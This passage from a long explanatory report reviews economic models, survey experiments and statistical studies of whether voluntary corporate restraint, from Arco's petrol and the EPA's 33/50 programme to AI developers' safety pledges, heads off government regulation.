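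Whether the company would bluff depends on how long it expects to benefit from the rule. Bluffing lowers its payoff by 44 in the first period and raises it by 27 in the second. If the second period matters less than about 1.65 times as much as the first, the company loses by bluffing. It then adopts early only if the technology really is cheap, so the government can safely respond with a rule.

If the later period matters more than that, the company sometimes bluffs. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is cheap, and would regulate only if they thought the chance was at least 50 per cent. The company then adopts early in a quarter of the cases where the technology is expensive. Early adoption raises the officials' estimate to exactly 50 per cent, so they regulate some of the time. As a result, they sometimes impose a rule that society would be better off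 without. (There is also an equilibrium in which officials ignore early adoption and the company never tries it, but Denicolò considers that one less reasonable.)

The strategy works only under fairly restrictive conditions. The efficient company must gain more from its rival's higher costs than it loses from its own. The rule must benefit society if compliance is cheap and harm it if compliance is expensive. Officials must be too pessimistic about costs to regulate without a signal, and the company must care enough about profits after the rule takes effect. Denicolò presents this as adding to the theory of pre-emption, not replacing it.

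He also considers a version in which the rival has not yet entered the market. In this example, entry costs 100. Without a rule, the newcomer would earn 111, so it would enter, and the established company would also earn 111. A rule requiring the clean technology would cut the newcomer's earnings to 85, so it would stay out, and the established company would earn 191 despite its higher costs. Society could still benefit from the rule if the dirty technology did enough harm.

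Denicolò's main real-world example is the oil company Arco, which developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California to base its 1996 standards on that fuel. The refiners' trade association strongly opposed the new rules, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Denicolò cites a later case study that found the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened. This fits the model but doesn't show that Arco developed the fuel to bring about regulation.

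A law that follows voluntary restraint could result from either strategy, because pre-emption can fail. A better clue is whether the company supported the law, as Arco did.

### Which companies move first

Early restraint can also signal that compliance is expensive. Suppose a regulator may later impose a rule and would go easier on companies that find it costly. Leniency would save a high-cost company 60, and early restraint would cost it 40. For a low-cost company, the figures are 15 and 20. The high-cost company gains 20 by restraining itself, while the low-cost company would lose 5 by copying it, so the regulator can tell them apart. This works only if leniency saves the high-cost company enough to outweigh its more expensive restraint. The company's conduct may also get worse once the rule arrives, because a lenient rule can require less than the company was doing voluntarily.

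A low-cost company may want to hide how easily it could comply. Suppose that early restraint costs it 5 and reduces the chance of a law from 60 to 30 per cent. If the law passes, lenient enforcement would cost the company 40 and strict enforcement 100. Officials will be lenient unless the company has already shown, by restraining itself, that it can comply cheaply. Restraint then has an expected cost of 35, compared with 24 for doing nothing, so the company does nothing. If officials always enforced the law strictly, doing nothing would have an expected cost of 60 and restraint would still cost 35, so the company would restrain itself. Flexible enforcement can therefore discourage companies from acting early.

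These motives lead different companies to move first:

| Reason for early restraint | Company most likely to move first | Outcome it wants |
|---|---|---|
| To make a law unnecessary | One that gains from leading, or that cannot rely on others to act | No law |
| To show that compliance is cheap | One with a cost advantage over its rivals | A law that binds everyone |
| To show that compliance is expensive | One with high costs | Lenient treatment if a law comes |
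| To prevent a law that officials could enforce flexibly | One that expects strict enforcement anyway | No law |

To use these predictions, an observer has to know something about each company's costs, which are hidden from outsiders in the signalling models. Size is a poor substitute for that information, because a large AI developer with an established safety team might find a rule cheaper to follow than a start-up would, but might also have more products that the rule would delay.

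### Giving up power instead of making a promise

As with corporate restraint, a government that makes political concessions under threat may withdraw them later. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use this problem to explain why wealthy elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote, rather than taking the cheaper option of offering them money and keeping political control.

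The players are a rich elite that holds power and a poor majority that can overthrow it. Revolution is a serious possibility in some periods and too destructive to be worthwhile in others. At the start of each period, everyone learns which kind it is. The elite then decides whether to extend the vote and, if it keeps power, how much to redistribute through taxes. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax.

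Suppose that redistribution gives the poor 10 a year, that a revolution would be worth 50 to them in total, and that everyone values a benefit next year at 90 per cent of the same benefit now. If the poor have the vote, they can secure 10 every year, which is worth 100 in total. If the elite keeps power, it will pay only in years when there is a threat of revolution. The value of its offer therefore depends on how often that threat returns:

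| Chance of a threat in any future year | Value to the poor of redistribution by the elite | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 | Extends the vote |
| 60% | 64 | Redistributes and keeps power |

When threats are rare, the poor know that the payments will soon stop. Even the largest payments the elite can offer are then worth less to them than a revolution, so the elite has to give up control of taxation to prevent one. It would have preferred a binding promise of 5 a year, which would have been worth 50, just enough to prevent the revolution, and would have cost it half as much. But nothing would make it keep that promise once the danger had passed.

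When threats are frequent, the elite has to keep paying, which makes its offer credible. A well-organised opposition can therefore make a transfer of power less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party at the time, created a welfare state while its elite kept power.

The result depends on the vote being harder to take back than the money. The model assumes that the elite can never withdraw the vote, although Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen. It also assumes that the poor act together and that any revolution succeeds. Giving the vote to only some of the poor works as a commitment only if they become the majority of voters, because otherwise the elite still decides what to pay.

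The historical evidence is less certain than the model's logic. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent by 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson consider the threat of revolution the main reason Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to poorer people, but they think other factors also contributed, including changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class. Later work by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality, so extending the vote may lead to redistribution less reliably than the model assumes. In 2018 Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction to *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, which is worth checking before relying on the paper's exact conditions.

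Beyond voting, too, an actor facing a threat that will soon fade may achieve little with a generous promise, and may have to give someone else the power to enforce the concession. For an AI developer, that might mean giving an outside body a legal right to stop a release. An advisory board that the company can overrule or dissolve would be more like giving the vote to a minority, who could still be outvoted.

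### Pledges in a race

AI developers also compete with one another, so a company that slows down to satisfy the public may lose its market to one that doesn't. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using an evolutionary game in which developers tend to copy the most successful strategies.

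Two developers race for a large prize, and each chooses between safe and unsafe development. Safe development is slower and costs more. In the main example, safe development costs 1 per round and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. The developers divide market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. The prize is 10,000, and a race takes an average of 100 rounds at the safe speed. Unsafe development can also cause a disaster, and the developer that took the risk then loses everything it gained.

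If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, each developer's average gain per round is as follows:

| Its own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Both developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe, but each gains by being unsafe whatever the other does. With these speeds, at any risk between about 33 and 78 per cent, developers tend to settle on unsafe development, even though both would do better if both were safe. Above 78 per cent, they tend to settle on safe development without any intervention. Below 33 per cent, they do better if both are unsafe. At 20 per cent, for instance, two unsafe developers would each average about 62 a round, compared with 51 if both were safe.

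Han and colleagues use "over-regulation" for penalties that make developers behave safely in this low-risk range. Their calculation counts only the developers' gains, and in their model a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If an accident could also harm the public, fast development would be worthwhile only at a lower level of risk, and some of the safety rules that count as over-regulation in the model would be justified.

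Han and colleagues propose letting developers agree to be safe before they race. The agreement takes effect only if both join, and a developer that refuses can take risks without punishment. If a developer joins and then breaks the agreement, its partner or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. Developers no longer need to know the exact level of risk in advance. In the simulations, openly unsafe developers prevail when the risk is low. At somewhat higher levels of risk, the most common strategy is to join an agreement, keep it and punish those who break it. At the highest levels, developers are safe without an agreement.

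Without punishment, an agreement would only make cheating easier. In the example above, a developer that persuaded its rival to be safe could raise its own average from 51 to 76.2 by breaking its word. A punishment of 1 unit of speed would slow the cheat from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the honest developer by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, it stays ahead. If punishing slows it by a full unit, it comes to a standstill, and in the simulations cheats begin to survive. Punishing those who join and cheat also isn't enough to deter developers from staying out of the agreement. The honest strategy has to be unsafe towards anyone who refuses to join, so that staying out brings no advantage.

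The paper therefore offers little support for pledges that a company can break without penalty. The word "voluntary" in its title refers only to joining the agreement. Developers who join are obliged to keep it, and Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to enforce it. Developers in the model can also see when a partner has been unsafe, which would be difficult in practice if a company had skipped a safety test in private.

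No player in this game can pass a law, so the model can't show whether a pledge would pre-empt one. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of work, objects that existing models mostly study winner-takes-all races and neglect the social setting. Users' expectations and regulators' scrutiny can affect what developers build and disclose, and companies can cooperate on safety tests. Adding a legislature to the model might strengthen the case for an agreement, since both developers would gain if the agreement prevented a law. It could also weaken the agreement if one developer expected the law to hurt its rival more.

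People playing a similar game responded to risk less simply than the theory might suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. Unsafe choices moved players forward faster but raised their own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers expected less unsafe play when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. Players were more likely to be unsafe after an opponent had been, or when they had fallen behind. Both findings came from exploratory analysis and need testing again, but they suggest that one visible breach could quickly undermine a pledge.

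Rivals may also slow down without a pledge or a threatened law if a disaster would hurt them both. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, they race. When it is high, holding back to let safety research catch up is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

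Restraint of this kind protects the companies' own profits, so it is neither a concession nor an act of conscience, and it may be much weaker than the public would want. Suppose that racing would make both companies' profits grow 5 percentage points faster each year than keeping pace with safety research. If they start level with safety research, they would earn more on average by racing together unless the risk of disaster was equivalent to at least about 5 per cent a year. They would accept this much risk because they count only the loss of their own future profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at a lower risk.

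Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain. In another version of the model, a company's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. A longer delay lets the company build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds, which makes racing in secret more tempting.

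## Experiments on voters, activists and officials

In formal models, early restraint can weaken demand for a law. Malhotra and colleagues tested this prediction in surveys of about 7,300 Americans between 2013 and 2016.

### What the surveys asked

The Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, recruited 2,374 of the activists by emailing a random selection of its members, donors and subscribers to its campaign alerts. The other 1,722 activists had signed an online petition urging Congress to act on climate change. The voters were 1,708 adults whom a polling firm chose to resemble the American population. The researchers emailed about 20,600 federal, state and local officials over two rounds; 923 completed the first survey and 608 the second. More than three-quarters of these officials worked in local government, so the results apply more to council members and mayors than to members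 of Congress.

The questions covered six environmental issues. Activists answered on three, chosen at random, and voters on two. For each issue, people read a short case for and against a strict law and said whether they wanted it. Then they imagined that companies had voluntarily agreed to do something milder, and answered again. The researchers randomly varied how demanding the pledge was and whether all the companies or only half had joined. Finally, people considered the same pledge with the other level of participation.

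| Proposed law | Stricter pledge | Weaker pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the sale of bluefin tuna | No fishing in 40% of the waters where the tuna live | No fishing in 20% of them |
| Make all new cars reach 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | 50 miles per gallon | 40 miles per gallon |
| Ban genetically modified foods | Label them all from 2014 | Label them all from 2020 |
| Ban neonicotinoids, insecticides that may kill bees | Train farmers in safe use, and stop selling to those whose crops attract bees | Train farmers only |
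| Ban plastic food and drink containers | 70% recycled content | 30% recycled content |
| Ban wind turbines where birds might be at risk | Cut bird deaths by 60% | Cut bird deaths by 25% |

Some of the weaker pledges added very little to existing rules. New cars and light trucks already had to average 38 to 39 miles per gallon by 2020, so a promise of 40 was barely an improvement, although it applied to every car rather than to the average. Insecticide labels already had to include instructions for avoiding harm to bees, so a pledge to train farmers went only slightly further. The weaker tuna pledge was a much bigger step, because only 2 to 3 per cent of the world's oceans were closed to tuna fishing at the time. The pledges fell far short of the laws, five of which were outright bans.

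### How far support fell

Malhotra and colleagues measured support on a seven-point scale and converted it to run from 0 to 100, so one step on the original scale equals about 17 points. The table gives the average fall in support among activists. Where it shows a range, the result differed slightly between the first, second and third issues people considered.

| Pledge | Audubon affiliates | Petition signers |
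|---|---|---|
| All companies, stricter | 20–21 points | 17–19 points |
| All companies, weaker | 13–16 points | 10–13 points |
| Half the companies, stricter | 2–3 points | 1 point |
| Half the companies, weaker | 1–3 points | About 0 |

These effects are large for a sentence or two of text, especially among people who already donate or sign petitions for environmental causes. When the whole industry joined, the average activist moved roughly one step down the scale. A weak pledge had more than half the effect of a strict one, as long as every company made it.

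Voters and officials also became less keen on the strict laws, even when the pledges were fairly modest. Malhotra and colleagues again found the clearest effects when every company took part. In the first survey of officials, the effect was about the same at the federal, state and local levels.

The researchers simulated the possible political effects. Supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of simulations when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when the whole industry made a weak pledge and 4 per cent when it made a strict one. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing, meaning a show of environmental concern with little behind it, may work. However, these results are projections from survey answers, not actual legislative votes.

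### Why it mattered that every company joined

Across the six issues, activists responded strongly to the weak pledge by all the companies but barely to the strict pledge by half of them. If people cared only about how much harm the companies prevented, participation should have mattered less than it did. Assuming all wind power companies are the same size, bird deaths fall by 30 per cent overall if half of them cut deaths by 60 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if all of them make the weaker pledge. For tuna, half the fleet avoiding 40 per cent of the waters is the same amount of restraint as the whole fleet avoiding 20 per cent.

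Malhotra suggests that a pledge can substitute for a law only when every company joins. A law binds the companies that would never volunteer, and that reason for having one still holds if half the industry has refused to act. A law may also be the only way to protect the tuna, since boats that have made no promise can fish in the waters that the others avoid. The reasoning is sensible, and it implies that a few companies that stay out can spoil most of the political benefit for those that join, even if the pledge still prevents most of the harm.

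The wording probably exaggerated the difference, because people who read about partial participation also read that the other companies were doing nothing, which is an obvious argument for a law. The order of the questions also mattered. A strict pledge by half the industry lowered Audubon affiliates' support for the law by 6 points when they considered it before hearing about full participation. When they had already considered a pledge by every company, the pledge by half the industry left their support about 1 point higher than at the start. But the order does not explain the whole gap. In a comparison of only the first pledge each affiliate read about, full participation still lowered support by 12 or 13 points more than partial participation did.

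### A smaller problem or a better opinion of the companies

After companies make a voluntary pledge, people might stop wanting a law because they think the companies are already solving the problem, or because the pledge makes them trust the companies more. Only the first reason fits the model by Maxwell and colleagues, in which citizens can stop pushing for a law without liking the industry any better.

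The ban questions cannot separate these explanations, because a pledge by the whole industry both does more about the problem and reflects well on more companies. A pledge could also give people a practical reason to stop supporting a ban. The surveys reminded them that a tuna ban would eliminate jobs and that an insecticide ban would raise food prices. If a pledge brings some of the benefit without the job losses or higher prices, the remaining benefit may no longer justify a ban.

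Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tried to measure directly why voluntary corporate efforts might change support for a law. (ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is a common label for corporate responsibility.) They argued that a voluntary effort could change how credible a company seems, how necessary or feasible a law seems, or how serious people think the problem is. Some of these changes would increase support for a law and others would reduce it, so they expected the overall effect to be small. They ran two experiments with a total of more than 2,800 Americans, using real companies and material based on real pledges.

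In one experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not, and then all of them gave their opinion of a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles. The pledges made the company seem more moral and more credible, but had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They also did not make people more likely to follow Coca-Cola's advice when the company took a position on the law.

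The other experiment was about neonicotinoids, the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest fall in support. Kim and colleagues described efforts by the retailer Walmart to reduce the harm to bees, along with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who read about the efforts than among those who did not. Two beliefs seemed to have opposite effects on support. People who had read about Walmart were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, which went with less support for a law. They were also less likely to expect Walmart to oppose a law, which went with more support. This is the best available evidence on why people change their minds, but it is indirect. The researchers randomly assigned the information, not the beliefs, so something else about the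 people who held those beliefs could explain part of the pattern.

These results favour the view that people stand down because they think the problem is shrinking, but they also cast doubt on how often people stand down at all. Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier test, with the whole industry taking part, and found no significant effect in their full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had understood the information as intended, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant drop.

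Kim and colleagues' result seriously challenges the original finding because they tested the issue most favourable to it. But the challenge applies mainly to the general public. They did not survey activists or officials, who are much better placed to start or stop a law, and the evidence on those groups still comes almost entirely from the original study.

### Do AI companies' commitments reduce demand for a law?

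No published experiment seems to have told people about AI companies' voluntary commitments and then measured whether they still wanted binding rules, although a small or very recent one could easily have been missed. In the closest study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical plans for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each plan favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and operated either nationally or internationally.

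In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people chose plans that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than plans that favoured innovation. Putting governments in charge instead of companies changed support by only about 3 points. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority, while Brazilians slightly preferred companies and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Many people may therefore care more about safety than about who makes the rules, so a convincing private scheme might satisfy them. But the experiment did not describe any promise a company had actually made, so it cannot show whether a promise reduces the demand for a law.

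It is also unclear whether trust in AI companies makes people less interested in regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which analysed an American survey from 2023, found that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions such as slowing development or banning advanced AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI needs regulation. The two questions differ, and someone who trusts the companies might easily oppose a ban but still want some rules. Both results are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if a commitment made people more trusting.

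Polls do show how much demand a concession would have to overcome, at least in the United States:

- In June 2026, 65 per cent of likely voters preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Government-led safety standards beat company-led ones by 62 to 24 per cent.
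- A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026 found that 73 per cent of adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, as reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*.
- A later Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 5 October, found that 80 per cent of Democratic voters and 61 per cent of Republican voters supported stricter regulation of AI. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* carried the results.

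The two Reuters/Ipsos polls cannot show whether voluntary restraint reassured people, because neither had a comparison group that knew nothing of the companies' actions. In the September poll, 69 per cent of people said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, and the October poll began just after companies had signed the Accord. Demand for a law might have been even higher without these events, or the companies' own warnings might have increased it.

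### How far the results might carry over to AI

Malhotra and colleagues asked people to suppose that every tuna company stayed out of certain waters, and then asked what the government should do. With a real AI commitment, people have to decide whether the company will honour it, and they may start out suspicious. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 43 per cent thought that the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Those were proposed regulations rather than voluntary pledges, but people probably would not trust an unenforceable promise much more.

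The surveys also measured opinions minutes after people had read about a pledge. The effect might be stronger when a real company advertises its restraint for years, or it might fade if people forget the pledge before a bill reaches a vote, and a single exposure tells us little about either. People read arguments for and against each ban, but no campaigner told them that the pledge was hollow, that companies had broken similar promises or that the industry was trying to avoid a law, all of which activists would say in a real dispute. Malhotra thought the findings made it more important for outside bodies to audit companies and tell the public what the companies were doing.

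Answering a survey takes almost no effort, while campaigning takes time and money. A pledge could therefore leave opinion unchanged and still persuade an environmental group to spend its budget elsewhere. It could also lower support among people who were never going to campaign, which would make little difference to the outcome. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts help companies that lobby regulators directly, or lead activists to press companies for changes instead of seeking laws.

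The biggest difference from AI may be the kind of law at stake. Most of the original questions offered a choice between a drastic ban and a milder pledge, so people who disliked the ban had an attractive way out. Many proposals for AI are closer to the pledges themselves, such as requiring developers to test their models before release. Someone who thinks that testing is a good idea may see no reason to leave it voluntary. Americans seem to have reacted this way in 2023, when leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Most people supported the commitments and also thought they should be more than voluntary, according to Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?*

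## Statistical studies of voluntary industry programmes

To study what companies and regulators do, researchers have made heavy use of the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database of American pollution. Since 1987, manufacturers that handle large amounts of certain chemicals have had to report their releases to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Companies measure their own pollution, but Vidovic and Khanna (2011) preferred the inventory to voluntary reports because reporting to it is compulsory. They cited evidence that companies had exaggerated their greenhouse gas cuts when they reported them voluntarily to the US government.

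Researchers can use the inventory to study whether companies restrain themselves more when a law looks more likely, and whether members of voluntary programmes pollute less. It is much less useful for finding out whether restraint prevents laws.

### Toxic releases and conservation groups

Maxwell and colleagues used the inventory to test their model's main prediction, that a greater threat brings more restraint. They chose 17 toxic chemicals and compared US states from 1987 to 1992. Total releases fell by 40 per cent over the period, and Maxwell and colleagues argue that regulation can't explain the fall because the chemicals were unregulated. The Montreal Protocol did cover two of the 17, as Innes and Sam note, but those two made up less than 15 per cent of releases in 1988.

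The 1998 version of the paper measures the pounds of chemicals released per dollar of goods shipped by the seven industries responsible for most of the pollution. Maxwell and colleagues could not observe how likely companies thought a law was, so they used a substitute, the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per 1,000 residents. A state with many members of these conservation groups has people who care about pollution and an organisation ready to lobby. The average was 2.2, and the range was from 0.3 to 8.2.

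A direct comparison of membership and pollution could be misleading, because pollution may affect membership. People might join an environmental group because a local factory pollutes, or environmentalists might prefer to live in clean states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore used two-stage least squares. They first predicted each state's membership from other facts about it, such as education levels and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote. Then they compared pollution with the predicted membership, allowing for differences in population, income, land and water area, the size of the polluting industries and the general downward trend.

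Each extra member per 1,000 residents was associated with releases per dollar that were lower by about 5 per cent of the average. This difference is modest, since releases per dollar were already falling by about 9 per cent of the average every year. Maxwell and colleagues also compared how much states improved between 1987 and 1992. Among states that started equally dirty, those with more members improved more, by about 11 per cent of the average for each extra member per 1,000 residents. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects permanent differences between states.

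The result could still have other explanations. The method assumes that education and voting affect pollution only through their effect on the threat of regulation, which is doubtful. A well-educated state may attract newer factories, or its chemical industry may make medicines instead of bulk solvents.

Group membership is also a crude measure of the threat of a new law, because conservation groups can act against polluters under existing laws too. Innes and Sam found that plants in states with more Sierra Club members faced more enforcement actions. A company in such a state might therefore clean up to avoid a fine, whether or not it expected a new law. Companies may also have responded to investors. Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that share prices fell when the EPA first published the inventory, and that the companies with the largest falls later cut their pollution more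 than others in their industry.

They note that Montana was the only state where releases per dollar did not fall, and suggest that organising was still too hard there for companies to need to make concessions. They point out that a single copper company had dominated the state's politics until the 1940s. This is possible, but it explains one exception after the fact.

### Who joined the 33/50 programme

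In 1991 the EPA began asking companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, compared with 1988. The 33/50 programme was voluntary, with no penalty for missing the targets. To join, a company only had to file a plan for reducing its releases. By 1995 the EPA had invited 10,167 companies and 1,294 (13 per cent) had accepted. Those that accepted had produced 59 per cent of the releases in 1990.

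Some companies had responded to public embarrassment before the programme began. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes how companies featured prominently in an advertisement about major polluters went straight to the EPA and pledged to improve.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied which chemical companies joined. They concluded that companies had strong incentives to join to gain public recognition and avoid the potential costs of legal liability and mandatory rules. Innes and Sam later considered a wider range of motives, using 325 companies from across manufacturing, about half of which had joined. They found no sign that companies joined to attract environmentally minded customers. This isn't surprising, since even researchers had to make an effort to find out which companies had joined.

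Trouble with regulators was a better predictor. A company that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join than a similar company that had not. Companies were also more likely to join if they operated in states with more Sierra Club members, which Innes and Sam interpret as some support for the pre-emption motive. In one version of their analysis, however, the relationship reverses once membership is about 50 per cent above average. The reversal might reflect an effect in the model by Maxwell and colleagues, in which companies may give up on pre-emption where citizens can organise very easily. It might also be an artefact of the curve that Innes and Sam fitted to the data.

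Joining required little of firms, so their pollution is a better measure of restraint than their participation. Innes and Sam found that a 10 per cent larger Sierra Club membership was associated with about 3 per cent lower releases, compared with roughly 1 per cent in the state data used by Maxwell and colleagues. The statistical evidence for the 3 per cent figure is fairly weak. But both studies found lower releases where membership was higher, and Innes and Sam allowed for differences in state liability laws, unlike Maxwell and colleagues in the 1998 analysis.

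### Did the programme reduce pollution?

Participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59 per cent between 1990 and 1996, while other companies cut theirs by 43 per cent. The programme might have caused the difference, or companies already planning to clean up might have been more willing to join.

Critics suspected that many participants had almost met the targets before they signed. The EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before the programme began, so companies could count cuts they had already made. In Innes and Sam's sample, however, participants had cut their releases by only 18.5 per cent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 per cent for non-participants, so the companies that joined still had more to do.

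Researchers disagree about how much of the later fall in releases to credit to the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme. Khanna and Damon put the reduction at less than 19 per cent. Innes and Sam estimated that it was more than 45 per cent of participants' 1990 releases, after correcting for the kind of company that tended to join. They also cite a 2007 analysis in which Vidovic and Khanna argued that the effect disappears once researchers allow for changes over time that affected participants and non-participants alike. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) again found that participants cut releases faster, but the effect was weaker when the analysis used company-level data on who had joined.

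The timing of Innes and Sam's result is also a little suspicious, because between 70 and 85 per cent of the estimated effect came in 1992, the programme's first full year. Companies may have made the easiest cuts first. But new equipment and processes take time to install, so some companies may have joined because they already had projects under way. The statistical correction is meant to address this, but it depends on a good model of why companies joined.

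Comparing participants with other companies could also understate the importance of voluntary restraint if companies feared a law covering the whole industry. Companies outside the programme would still have had a reason to cut their pollution, so both groups would improve and the difference between them would be small.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's own programme had worse results. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in 1989. The study followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies were members of the association in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

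King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by danger, using the official thresholds for reporting accidental spills. A pound of a very toxic substance such as arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated the expected pollution of a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below that level.

Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme had not obviously held back the industry as a whole. But the industry improved faster after 1989 because companies outside the association sped up, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined.

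The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up members' improvement is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test could detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it had little chance of finding one. Members might have reported their pollution more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. If so, they had fewer easy cuts left to make, and their slower progress would be weaker evidence against the programme. The study did not measure accidents, although several of the programme's codes dealt with safety.

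### Adverse selection and outside checks

Adverse selection means that the people or companies most eager to join a scheme are the ones its other members least want. For example, people who expect to fall ill are keener to buy health insurance. In a voluntary safety programme, a company with a poor record may join to look safer than it is, because outsiders who can't tell the members apart will give them all the same credit. Membership is then weaker evidence that a company is safe, and safer companies have less reason to stay.

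Members of Responsible Care tended to pollute more than other companies of the same size in the same branch of the industry. They also tended to operate in more polluting branches, to specialise in chemicals and to have well-known names. King and Lenox measured name recognition by asking business students which companies they recognised. A well-known chemical company has a lot to lose if the industry's reputation collapses, so it may have good reason to join even if it expects others to free-ride.

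This doesn't show that dirty companies joined to shield themselves from scrutiny. The association dates from 1872, and companies that were already members in 1989 had to adopt the new codes. King and Lenox found no surge of dirty companies joining the programme or of clean ones leaving afterwards, either of which would have been better evidence.

Members faced little risk of punishment if they did nothing. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox contrast it with the American nuclear industry, whose association twice gave its own assessment of a member to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

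Outside certification can make membership less useful as cover, because a company then has to satisfy a certifier that doesn't benefit from the company's good reputation. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argued that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He also cited a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

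By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the industry's response in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Nick Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, thought it remarkable that the programme had added mandatory compliance and auditing. However, King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether certification made members cleaner. An auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without checking whether it pollutes less.

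King and Lenox could do this research only because the law required companies to publish comparable data, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is closer to those industries, because ratings of how well developers keep their commitments depend heavily on what the developers choose to disclose.

### Laws that never came

It is much harder to measure whether voluntary restraint prevents laws than whether it cuts pollution, because pollution cuts appear in the inventory. If a company persuades people not to campaign for a law, there may be no bill, hearing or vote for a researcher to count. The absence of a law could also be due to a hostile legislature, a recession or a public that lost interest.

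Comparing industries with and without voluntary programmes doesn't solve the problem, because industries tend to adopt programmes when they are already in trouble. In a chapter published by the National Academies, Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. These are also the industries that legislators are most likely to regulate.

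An invented example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose that 100 industries face a strong threat of regulation and all adopt voluntary programmes, which reduce the number facing a new law from 60 to 40. Another 100 industries face little threat, adopt no programmes and get 10 new laws. A researcher would find four times as many new laws among the industries with programmes and might conclude that voluntary restraint encourages regulation, even though it prevented 20 laws.

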